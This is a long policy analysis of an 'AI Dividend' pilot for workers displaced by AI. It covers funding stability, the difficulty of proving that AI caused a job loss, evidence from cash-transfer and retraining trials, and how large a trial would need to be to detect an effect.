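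### Unsteady revenue and laws that may not last

Money from a single industry can rise and fall sharply. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which has invested the state's oil revenue since 1976, is the usual model for a public AI dividend. Schena and the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* report that its annual payment was over $3,200 a person in 2022, $1,000 in 2025 and $1,200 in 2026. A family can't plan its rent around a payment that varies this much. If AI shares lost a quarter of their value, Sanders's 5% dividend would fall from about $1,020 to $770.

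Taxes on profits can fall even further short of expectations. Congress began taxing windfall oil profits in 1980, when forecasters expected the tax to raise about $393 billion over the following decade. Oil prices fell, the tax raised about $80 billion before deductions, and Congress repealed it in 1988. Kelly's tax on excess profits could also fall short, but his $30 billion advance would let the fund pay benefits before the revenue arrived. Governments can also borrow in a bad year, as they do to pay unemployment benefits in a recession. Charities like the Fund for Guaranteed Income have no comparable way to cover a shortfall.

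Political opposition can end a tax before it raises anything. Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Programmes tend to last longer once many people receive money from them. Unemployment insurance dates from 1935, and Alaska has paid its dividend every year since 1982, though lawmakers have reduced it when the state needed money. A small payment to everyone may therefore be harder to repeal than a larger one to the few people who have lost work. Attaching help for displaced workers to unemployment insurance would give it some of the same protection, because anyone with a job might need that insurance one day.

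## Deciding who has lost work to AI

Unlike unemployment insurance, a fund for workers displaced by AI has to determine whether each applicant lost work because of AI. Otherwise it can't distinguish displaced workers from other unemployed Americans, who number close to 7 million at an unemployment rate of about 4%.

Deciding who has lost work to AI becomes harder once the organisers ask AI companies to pay. A donor needs only to believe that the recipient is struggling, but a company told that it owes the money can answer that it did no harm. The organisers would then have to show that the person lost work because of AI and that the AI came from that company, and they might be able to show only the first. They could avoid this dispute by asking companies to pay because they profit from AI, but the payment would then be closer to a tax than to compensation.

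### The pilot's test

Staff at the AI Commons Project judge applicants to the AI Dividend by their survey answers about how AI has disrupted their work. It is not publicly known what proof they ask for. An applicant can use a dismissal letter to show that a job ended, but has no paperwork for an opening that never appeared.

The pilot still has good reasons to count lost pay and openings as well as lost jobs. Moneywise reports that Cort told Merchant the few jobs her students had found were often demeaning, because employers had them review repetitive tasks and validate code that AI had written. A count of layoffs would miss someone in such a job, even though AI may be why it is worse than the one she trained for.

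A generous reading of the rules does little harm in a program with 50 places. Mistakenly admitting ten people who had lost work for other reasons would cost at most $120,000, and the money would still go to people who needed it. A national fund that paid 208,000 people for a year with the same error rate would misdirect about $500 million, and the companies paying into it would have good reason to contest claims.

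### Replaced by a voice system

AICV lists call-centre workers replaced by AI voicebots among the pilot's intended recipients. Even in this case, which seems to be the easiest, it can be impossible to tell who lost work to AI. Suppose a bank employs 200 people to answer its phones. Customers start using the bank's app, calls fall by 10%, and the bank needs only 180 people. It then buys a voicebot that handles a third of the remaining calls, so the bank needs only 120. The app has eliminated 20 jobs and the voicebot 60. But if the bank dismisses all 80 people on the same day, nobody can tell which 60 lost their jobs to the voicebot.

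A fund should therefore admit all 80 and ask companies to pay for 60. The bank should pay first, through severance, because it chose to cut staff and keeps most of the savings. There is also a fair case for charging the developer, which sold the system as a way to answer calls with fewer people and takes part of the savings through its price. If the developer built its product on another company's language model, a levy on AI revenue could collect from both companies, whereas a claim for compensation would have to divide the blame between them.

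In customer service, the typical person who has lost work to AI may be a young worker rather than an experienced one. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, found in payroll data that employment fell among the youngest customer service workers but held steady or grew among older ones.

### Never hired

Some of the best evidence of harm from AI concerns graduates who cannot find a first job, even though they have no employer to blame. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that covered between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other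 three. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones.

This gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, with little change in how many left. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of widespread job loss. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment held steady or grew in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

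Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened, and it persists when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work and higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it began to open before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger among the ADP employers in their sample, which tend to be big firms, than in national surveys.

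In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards argues that a weak job market could explain almost all of young people's trouble finding work. Interest rates began rising in 2022 and hiring slowed. With more applicants for each job, employers could ask for experience even in entry-level roles. This is plausible, but a weak market should also have hurt young people in occupations less exposed to AI, where the Stanford data show employment growth.

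French research partly supports the Stanford findings. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Lower turnover may account for some of the decline in hiring, since fewer jobs need filling when fewer people leave.

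Canadian evidence is closer to Edwards's view. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in November 2026 in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Even if AI caused the whole American gap, it would have eliminated only 19 of every 100 jobs that young people in exposed occupations would otherwise have had. A graduate with hundreds of rejections can't show that one of those 19 jobs would have been hers. No particular company should have to pay her. An industry-wide levy or general taxation is a better source of help.

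Molly Kinder, who led research on AI and work at the Brookings Institution, would still have employers pay some of the cost. In Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, she proposes a fund that would make companies that cut young workers pay for white-collar apprenticeships. Officials could compare each firm's junior hiring with its own past, without identifying the people it would have hired. They would catch a bank that halved its graduate intake but miss a start-up that never hired graduates. They would also charge a firm that cut hiring because its sales had collapsed, unless they looked at the reason for the cut.

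### Cut to pay for data centres

Some people lose their jobs to AI even though no software takes over their work. An employer may dismiss an engineer to free up money for data centres and leave her tasks undone. Companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm counts announced job cuts, said in April that the money for the jobs being cut was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work.

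Some former Oracle employees in touch with the AI Dividend may be in this position, since Oracle was spending heavily on data centres when it laid them off. Their difficulty finding new work may have another cause. Cort told Business Insider that many had spent years on one old part of a Java code base and had not kept up with newer methods.

The employer should pay in this case. It chose how to spend its budget, and it would owe the engineer the same severance if it had spent the money on a new headquarters. The company that supplies the chips or the AI model is no more responsible for the layoff than the builder of that headquarters would be. Data centres also create work. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to them is 319,000 jobs above trend, but these jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few laid-off engineers could easily take one.

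The engineer would probably qualify under the pilot's broad scope. A rule that required AI to be doing her old work would exclude her, although she needs the money just as much.

### AI washing and the layoff counts

The employer often has the best evidence of why a job ended, but it may not give the real reason. "AI washing" means blaming AI for cuts that a firm made for other reasons. Edwards describes a company that hired too many people in the pandemic, worries about the economy and hopes AI will let it manage with fewer staff. It names AI in the press release because shareholders like that explanation best. She says the company may not know how much AI mattered, because it had so many motives. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, also found that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons.

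Companies can also have reasons to play down AI's role in layoffs. When Epic Games laid off more than 1,000 people, it insisted that it was not replacing them with AI, Gizmodo reports. If the law charged employers for each job lost to AI, many that now advertise their use of AI would probably also deny replacing workers with it.

Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs includes a job only if the company announced layoffs and named AI as the reason. It leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that employers never advertise, and teams that shrink as people leave. The count averages about 5,000 jobs a month since May 2023. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026.

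Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI vary too much to track what AI can do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, Lichtenberg reports. AI did not become less capable over those five months, so the thirtyfold drop probably reflects a few large announcements and changes in the reasons companies gave.

Asking workers produces a much higher number. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers, about 3% said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023 (Fortune, 2026). That is fewer than 40 people, but the same share of a workforce of 170 million would be about 5 million, roughly 25 times Goldman's count. Some of the difference must come from small firms and quiet dismissals that never reach the news. Workers can also be wrong about the cause. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in layoffs or job postings in more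 exposed occupations as AI spread, although workers who used AI more were more afraid of losing their jobs. The pilot's survey relies on the same kind of self-report, so staff have good reason to check the answers.

Proving that AI caused a job loss may become harder as more people need help. Goldman expects AI eventually to displace one in 11 workers, and its research shows that companies have tended to delay automation-related layoffs until downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In a recession, almost every employer can attribute layoffs to falling sales as well as to new software.

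### Proof of cause under Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has already tried to help people according to why they lost their jobs. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers harmed by imports. At first, workers had to show that a tariff cut was the major cause of the rise in imports, and that those imports were the major cause of their unemployment. No group of workers met this test until 1969. A 1974 law relaxed the test, requiring only that imports be an important cause, not necessarily the biggest one.

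Workers had to qualify as a group before any of them could claim. Under the later rules, three or more workers, their union, their employer or a state agency could petition the Department of Labor. An investigator asked the employer for figures on sales, production and jobs, and often asked its customers whether they had switched to imports. If the department certified the group, each member applied to the state for retraining, longer income support and other help. The economist Benjamin Hyman found that some investigators were more lenient than others, so certification depended partly on luck.

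The rules also excluded people whose losses were easy to see. In the early 2000s the department rejected programmers whose jobs had moved abroad because, it said, their software was not a physical article. It changed this policy in 2006 after workers challenged it in court, and Congress extended the programme to service workers in 2009.

There is no complete count of eligible people who missed out, because workers whose group never petitioned left no record. But the programme clearly reached little of the harm. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American areas with more and less exposure to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, government payments to residents rose by about $58 a head. Trade Adjustment Assistance supplied 23 cents of this, while disability insurance supplied more than thirty times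 as much. Tying trade assistance to a direct cause also excluded some of the people who received those payments, such as a waiter whose customers had worked at the closed factory.

The programme's wider rules expired in mid-2021, again excluding most service workers. On 1 July 2022 the department lost its authority to certify new groups, because Congress had not renewed it. Workers who had already qualified could keep their benefits, but someone who lost a job to imports the following month could not get any.

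A similar programme for AI would have even less evidence to work with. Customs officers record imports as they enter the country, but companies use AI inside their own systems and decide what to disclose. Freelance copywriters and graduates looking for a first job would have no group of dismissed colleagues to petition with.

### Helping people whatever the cause

Edwards would rather help anyone who is out of work. She asks whether the government would act differently if 7.5 million people lost their jobs instead of 7 million, and points out that many unemployed people already go without help. She argues that public support worked in the pandemic because it responded to lost income, whatever type of job people had lost. A fund that worked this way could pay people sooner, and employers would gain nothing by disguising the reason for a layoff.

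The fund would also have to help many more people. Paying the AI Dividend's stipend to every unemployed American for a year would cost about $80 billion. Most would not need it for that long, since the average spell of unemployment lasts less than three months, according to Edwards. Paying a year of stipends only to people who had been looking for work for more than six months, recently about a quarter of the unemployed, would cost about $20 billion.

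AI companies could fairly object to paying for a bricklayer who lost his job when house-building slowed. Extra help could also be justified when a whole occupation shrinks, because a call-centre worker may then have no similar job to apply for. *Resilient by Design* proposes longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for people displaced by AI, and a small cash payment to everyone from a tax on the digital sector. Someone who couldn't prove that AI was the cause would still get the cash, but officials would have to judge claims for the larger benefits.

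With only 50 places, the AI Dividend has to turn people away, and it could select applicants using facts its staff can check, such as how long an applicant has been out of work, how little income she has, and whether employment in her occupation is falling. The organisers could then ask AI companies to contribute in proportion to their revenue, without tracing each recipient's loss of work to a particular company. Dean Grey could qualify under such rules without anyone establishing why his hundreds of applications failed.

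## What cash and training do for people out of work

The AI Dividend starts with money, because Salazar doubts that people can get much out of retraining if they can't pay the rent. Most of the large company funds start with courses, coaching and job placement. Each side expects its approach to get more people into good jobs. Researchers have tested much of both approaches, but mostly on people whose circumstances differ from those of the pilot's recipients.

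The most reliable evidence on cash comes from randomised trials, in which a lottery decides who gets the payments and who joins a comparison group. If the groups are large enough, a later difference between them is probably due to the money. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (2023) reports on a trial in Stockton, California. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch. *The Design and Impact of Cash Transfers* (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers the Fund for Guaranteed Income's own programme in Compton.

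| | Stockton | OpenResearch | Compton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | California | Illinois and Texas | California |
| Monthly payment | $500 | $1,000 | $300 to $600, depending on family size |
| Duration | two years from February 2019 | three years from November 2020 | two years from February 2021 |
| Recipients | 131 | 1,000 | 695 households |
| Comparison group | 200 | 2,000, who got $50 a month | 1,402 households |

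News reports on Stockton usually mention 125 recipients, but the published trial counts 131.

### The OpenResearch study

Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed the OpenResearch study in 2016. He expected technology to eliminate jobs, wanted to reduce poverty, and thought equal opportunity was impossible without some form of guaranteed income, according to OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024). University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study* reports that OpenAI, through OpenResearch, supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments. That figure may include the $14 million Altman gave of his own money. In either case, OpenAI or Altman has already funded monthly cash payments totaling eight times the AI Dividend's $3 million goal.

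The participants were between 21 and 40 and had low incomes. Their households had earned about $29,900 in the year before the study, so $1,000 a month raised their income by 40%. At the start, 58% of participants had a job.

The payments reduced work moderately. Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group, 63% of whom were working, and they worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. These figures come from the January 2026 revision, which combines surveys with state employment records. The estimated fall in employment was 2.3 points using surveys alone and 6.6 using the records alone, partly because the records miss some contract and gig work. Recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than they otherwise would have, or 16 cents less for each extra dollar of cash. Their partners also worked less. Most of the time freed up went to leisure.

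Vivalt and colleagues did not find that cash led people to better jobs, though its supporters often argue that it lets people hold out for one. The study used 35 measures of job quality, covering pay, benefits, stability and treatment at work, and its results rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients spent longer out of work, 8.6 months at a time on average compared with 7.8. They were more likely to apply for jobs but sent fewer applications, about 4.7 in three months compared with 5.5, although that difference could be chance.

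The results give Salazar's argument about retraining a little support. OpenResearch's *Education & Job Training* reports that recipients were 3.3 percentage points more likely to have taken education or job training in the final year. The increase was larger among those who started with the lowest incomes, which fits his view that poverty makes it harder to study. CBPP's *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, by a think tank that favours more generous income support, emphasises that people in their twenties spent most of the time they took from work on education. But Vivalt and colleagues found no significant effect on degrees, and the pattern by age is not statistically reliable once they allow for the number of outcomes they tested.

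*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that cash brought large improvements in stress and food security, but they soon faded. Recipients used hospitals and dentists more, but their physical health did not improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients spent at least $300 more a month, mainly on housing, food and cars. Their savings rose slightly, but so did their debts, which left their net worth almost unchanged.

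The AI Dividend lasts a year at most, so its recipients might get most of the relief that OpenResearch's participants felt over three years. But the study's first year fell during the pandemic, when an extra $1,000 may have eased more worry than it would now. A shorter stipend should also reduce work less, since the effect on employment grew over time before shrinking towards the end of the study. Once the payments stopped, there was no longer a statistically significant gap in employment, so three years of cash do not seem to have put people off work permanently.

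### Stockton and Compton

Stockton's results look much better for cash, but chance could easily explain the difference between recipients and the comparison group. In the first year, the share of recipients with full-time jobs rose from 28% to 40%, seven points more than the comparison group's rise from 32% to 37%. Supporters have quoted these figures ever since, but a trial with 131 recipients can reliably detect only a gap of about 16 points or more. The second year coincided with the pandemic, so it is hard to tell whether the early gain would have lasted.

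The Compton study found no overall change in hours worked. Recipients were five percentage points less likely to be working, which is close to the OpenResearch result but could be chance in a study of this size. Not counting the payments, their households had $333 a month less income than the comparison group. They also spent $302 a month less, which suggests they used some of the money to pay down debts or buy cars.

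These averages combine opposite reactions. People who had been working less than 20 hours a week became 13 percentage points less likely to work. Single mothers worked about six hours a week more, perhaps because the money paid for childcare or transport, although the evidence for this is weaker. A stipend for people out of work could likewise help some parents take a job and let others stay at home.

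Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested how often to pay, giving half the recipient households money twice a month and the other half the same total in quarterly sums. Those paid twice a month owed $1,074 less on credit cards than the comparison group, a larger reduction than among those paid quarterly. This suggests that more frequent payments suit people with monthly bills, which gives the AI Dividend good reason not to pay a year's stipend at once.

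Compton's recipients worried less about eviction, but their general financial security and psychological well-being did not clearly improve. Only 51% of households answered the follow-up survey, a serious weakness if people who were doing badly were harder to reach. Still, some of the researchers worked at an institute that had helped set up the programme, and they published these results even though its supporters had probably hoped for better ones.

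### Why reviews of cash pilots disagree

Two reviews reached nearly opposite conclusions about how cash affects employment. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) looked at more than 40 pilots and concluded that cash strengthens employment, because full-time work among participants rose substantially in nearly 60% of them. Corinth and Mayhew's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counted 122 pilots, which paid a total of $481 million to more than 40,000 people, and focused on the 30 randomised trials with published employment results. On average, cash raised employment by 0.8 percentage points in these trials, but lowered it by 3.2 points in the four with at least 500 recipients.

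One review comes from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash, and the other from Corinth and Mayhew at the American Enterprise Institute, which tends to be sceptical of it. Differences in method explain much of their disagreement. Most of the pilots ran while the economy was recovering from the pandemic, so many participants would have found work anyway, and only a comparison group can show how many. The Economic Security Project included participants' own accounts and pilots without random assignment. Corinth and Mayhew's approach is more reliable for measuring the effect on employment, though they warn that the pilots were often small and lost touch with an average of 37% of their participants.

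The results of the 30 trials range from a fall of 18.9 points in employment to a rise of 20 points. Similar payments are unlikely to have had such different effects. Half the trials had 151 recipients or fewer, and small groups produce extreme results by chance. The results of the four large trials are much closer together.

A more recent trial in Alameda, a city near San Francisco, paid people from December 2023 to December 2025, after the worst of the pandemic. The City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026) found that recipients and the comparison group worked similar hours, but recipients were less likely to work full time and more likely to work part time.

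In *Right on Time*, Hashash, Tellman and Semery-Palumbo (2026) make a case for cash that fits the AI Dividend better. They argue that averages hide its value, which is greatest when someone is going through a change such as leaving prison, having a baby or losing a job. In one of their examples, a Seattle pilot for people with serious barriers to employment, the share with jobs rose from 37% to 66% in ten months. But when a programme enrols people who are out of work, many of them will usually find jobs anyway. In the OpenResearch comparison group, people who were out of work stayed out for less than eight months on average.

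Another of their examples, a randomised trial in Baltimore, is better evidence. Parents aged 18 to 24 who got $1,000 a month were more than twice as likely as the comparison group to apply to college or professional training, which supports the idea that money makes retraining possible. But people who apply may not finish a course or get a job, and Hashash and colleagues chose their examples from more than 250 pilots, some of which would have had striking results by luck.

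### People who have just lost professional jobs

Most of these trials chose people because they were poor, and many participants already had jobs. An OpenResearch participant may have been deciding whether to drop a shift, while a laid-off engineer has to decide how long to search and which offer to take. The AI Dividend replaces a smaller share of pay for people who earned more. Someone who used to earn $120,000 gets a tenth of her old pay, so she has a strong reason to keep looking for work, while a call centre worker who earned $35,000 gets about a third.

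The OpenResearch results suggest that graduates would react less to cash. Wage earnings did not fall among participants with a bachelor's degree, about a fifth of the total, whereas people without degrees cut back. But participants who started with higher incomes reduced their earnings more. Both comparisons involve small groups, so neither reliably predicts what a professional would do.

Many professionals may also need less help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scored occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 34.7 million people in the jobs most exposed to AI, 23.9 million were in occupations with above-average scores, and nearly 11 million were in occupations with lower scores. The AI Dividend's first recipients seem closer to the lower-scoring group, since many were low-income tech workers or had been unemployed for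 more than a year. The trials of cash for poor households may therefore apply to them better than their job titles suggest.

Research on unemployment benefits and severance pay covers people who have actually lost jobs. Some of the best comes from Austria, where workers qualified for severance of two months' pay after three years' service. In *Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior* (2007), David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber compared workers just above and just below that cutoff. Those who got the money found work 8% to 12% more slowly, and their next jobs were no better. Extending unemployment benefits from 20 weeks to 30 also slowed people's return to work without improving their jobs.

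In *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?* (2017), Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber found that nine more weeks of Austrian unemployment benefits raised pay in the next job by about 0.5%, or $250 a year on a $50,000 salary. They suggest that longer benefits give people time to find a better employer, but that employers may offer less to someone who has been out of work for longer. These opposing effects could explain why studies in other countries, most of them European, differ on later pay.

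Cash can slow people's return to work by letting them keep looking, which is not always a failure. In a 2008 study of American unemployment benefits, Chetty estimated that this effect explained about 60% of the extra time people spent out of work. He attributed the rest to benefits stopping when someone takes a job, which makes work less rewarding. Severance avoids this problem because people keep it even if they take a job. The OpenResearch payments did too, and Vivalt and colleagues note that they lengthened time out of work by less than studies of longer unemployment benefits would suggest.

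The AI Dividend, too, could avoid discouraging work by letting recipients keep the stipend after they find a job. Stopping the payments then would free money for other applicants, but someone who took a part-time job at $1,200 a month would lose the $1,000 stipend and gain only $200.

### General retraining programmes

The case for starting with training is weaker than the spending on it suggests, at least for ordinary public programmes. The largest American test covered the federal programmes for adult job seekers and laid-off workers, which served about 7 million people and cost $1.8 billion, or roughly $260 per person. Between November 2011 and April 2013, Mathematica, a research company, and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers to three levels of help. One group could use only basic services, such as job listings. A second could also get one-to-one help from staff,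 and a third could get funded training as well.

One-to-one help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 a person, or 7% to 20%, over the 30-month follow-up, according to D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues (2015) in *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*. Adding access to funded training brought no clear further gain in that time. This may be partly because many people without this access found courses elsewhere, so the trial compared people with more training to people with less. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), in a later report from the same evaluation, caution that the results might have been different in a stronger economy or with better funding.

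These results suggest that individual attention from the AI Dividend's mentors, which is easy to overlook, may improve recipients' job prospects more than the coursework does. The mentors' role is much like that of the staff in the federal programmes. The trial tested help from people, so its results may not apply to RAISE US's AI-assisted coaching.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) found that the current federal retraining system largely failed to make workers less vulnerable to automation as computers spread. But very few people in the study received formal retraining, so the failure may have more to do with a complicated, underfunded system than with retraining itself.

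Hyman, Lahey and colleagues are more optimistic in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*. They followed 1.9 million periods of publicly funded training between 2012 and 2024 and compared trainees with similar people who got only job-search help. Among workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022 to 2024. At that later rate, a trainee would gain $12,000 a year, as much as the AI Dividend's full stipend, and the gain could continue after a stipend ended.

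That estimate may be too high because people were not randomly assigned to training. Those who sign up for a course and finish it may be more determined than those who ask only for job listings, and researchers cannot fully correct for this. Most of the gain came from people moving to occupations less exposed to AI, with a smaller part from training in skills that complement AI. This supports Cort's idea of steering some participants towards healthcare or a skilled trade, but it is less encouraging for the aspiring engineers who want to stay in software.

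### Training built around employers

Training works better when employers help shape it. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues review randomised trials of American programmes that prepare low-wage workers for jobs in one industry, such as healthcare or information technology. They report that these programmes raised earnings by 12% to 34%, mainly by getting participants into better-paid occupations, and that the gains lasted.

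These programmes combine technical training with advice, practice in workplace skills and direct links to employers. They also select applicants carefully, which probably helps them keep employers' trust but means they turn away many of the people who most need help. A programme that chose participants because they were facing homelessness, as some of the AI Dividend's are, might not achieve the same results.

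Trials in poorer countries also suggest that workplace experience helps people find work or earn more. In a review by J-PAL, a research network specialising in randomised trials, seven of twelve vocational programmes with an internship or on-the-job training improved employment or earnings. One in Kenya made young men 15% more likely to have a job, though the results for women were inconclusive. The AI Dividend's projects offer some of this experience, but an internship also introduces trainees to an employer who might hire them.

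Meta's programme is the company commitment closest to this model, because it trains people for a guaranteed job. RAISE US could also use the model, since its donors include employers. But AI may reduce the number of entry-level jobs these programmes depend on. Most of the trials took place before 2020, when a beginner could still expect to find work in IT support. If companies hire fewer beginners, good training may only change which applicants get the remaining jobs.

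### Programmes that combine cash and training

The clearest American success combined a stipend with a course. Year Up, a nonprofit, gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes followed by a six-month internship at a company, with a stipend throughout. In a randomised trial with about 2,500 applicants, those offered a place were earning roughly $1,900 a quarter more than the control group within two years of applying, a gain of about 50%. The gains were still large several years later. The programme cost about $28,000 per participant, and the companies that took interns paid more than half.

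Year Up resembles the AI Dividend with employers added. The trial compared the whole package with no place in the program, so the stipend's contribution cannot be separated out. Some participants would surely have had to drop out without the stipend, but the internships may account for most of the later earnings.

Trade Adjustment Assistance also combined retraining with income support. Approval depended partly on which investigator handled the petition, so Benjamin Hyman could compare similar workers who did and did not get help in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that decade. This is probably the closest evidence for the AI Dividend's approach, since these people had lost established jobs and needed an income while they retrained. However, their support could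 last for two years or more, and most had worked in factories.

A trial in Rwanda used public lotteries to assign 1,848 poor, underemployed young people to job training, cash, both or neither, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Benchmarking Cash To An Employment Program In Rwanda* and J-PAL. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022), in *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness*, found that training increased working hours, savings and well-being. Cash grants that cost the same as the training improved all of these and also raised income and wealth. Training did better only at teaching people about business, and giving someone both brought little beyond the sum of the separate effects.

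McIntosh and Zeitlin report in *Youth Employment and Productivity* that cash and training both still had some benefits after three and a half years. The result casts doubt on the assumption that training is always worth its price. But a young Rwandan could use a grant to buy livestock or tools and start earning at once, while a laid-off American copywriter would spend most of her stipend on rent and still need someone to hire her.

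Two programmes that pay people while they train may provide more American evidence. One in Los Angeles gave $1,000 a month to community college students preparing for healthcare careers, and New Mexico is paying adults the same amount while they train for jobs in fields such as construction and renewable energy. Neither programme tests whether displaced professionals need cash before they can benefit from a course.

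### What the pilot can prove

The AI Dividend had published no results by early December 2026. No public account of the pilot, including Business Insider's in May, mentions a comparison group, and staff choose the recipients rather than selecting them at random. If 30 of the 50 recipients found work within a year, the organisers could not tell how many would have done so without the programme.

If there are more eligible applicants than places, the program could still create a comparison group by assigning the next places by lottery and following the applicants who miss out. This would cost little beyond surveys and perhaps a small payment for answering them. But with so few people, the comparison would detect only a very large effect, even if the lottery were fair.

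A standard formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a study of a given size is likely to find:

**Minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p is the share of the comparison group that finds work. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The square root measures how much the gap between the two groups would vary by chance from one study to the next. This variation is largest when p is one half, because each person's outcome is then hardest to predict.

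If half the comparison group finds work and each group has 50 people, the square root is 0.1. Multiplying it by 2.8 gives 0.28, or 28 percentage points.

| People in each group | Minimum detectable effect | Share of recipients who would have to find work |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 40 points | 90% |
| 50 | 28 points | 78% |
| 250 | 12.5 points | 62.5% |

The formula slightly overstates the figure for the smallest groups, but no refinement would make 25 people enough. In the OpenResearch study, $1,000 a month changed employment by about four percentage points, and even in the small pilots that Corinth and Mayhew reviewed, the largest change was 20 points. With groups of 50, only a gap of about 20 points or more counts as significant, so a trial with 50 recipients would very probably find no significant effect even if the programme worked. If it did find one, the estimate would almost certainly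 be too high.

Three million dollars would pay for 250 full-year stipends. A trial with 250 people in each group could detect a difference as small as 12.5 points, which is a big effect for a job programme but a possible one for a year of cash, mentoring and practical work. Because people in the comparison group cost so little, the organisers could also enrol 1,000 of them, which would lower the minimum to about 10 points. A larger comparison group would help the present pilot less, because with 50 recipients the minimum stays close to 20 points however many people they are compared with.

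Losing touch with participants would make a trial less able to detect an effect. In Corinth and Mayhew's review, an average of 37% of participants stopped answering. At that rate, a trial that started with 250 people in each group would end with about 158 in each and could detect only differences of 16 points or more. The organisers could reduce the loss by paying the comparison group for its time. OpenResearch did this and still had answers from 96% of participants near the end of its study.

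The trial could also measure earnings, months out of work and missed rent payments, which give more detail than whether someone has a job on a particular day. It could measure stress and food security too. The OpenResearch study suggests that a first year of cash affects these most, so a modest trial would have a better chance of detecting a change in them. An improvement in either would support the stipend as relief, but wouldn't show that it helps people find work.

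Comparing recipients with people who got no help also couldn't show whether cash or training made the difference, because the AI Dividend offers every recipient both. To test whether the stipend adds anything, the organisers would have to give one group training alone and another group training with cash. If the stipend changed employment by four percentage points, as in the OpenResearch study, a trial would need about 2,450 people in each group to detect the change reliably. The stipends would cost about $29 million, which is nearly ten times the organisers' $3 million goal but about 15% of Anthropic's $200 million research fund.
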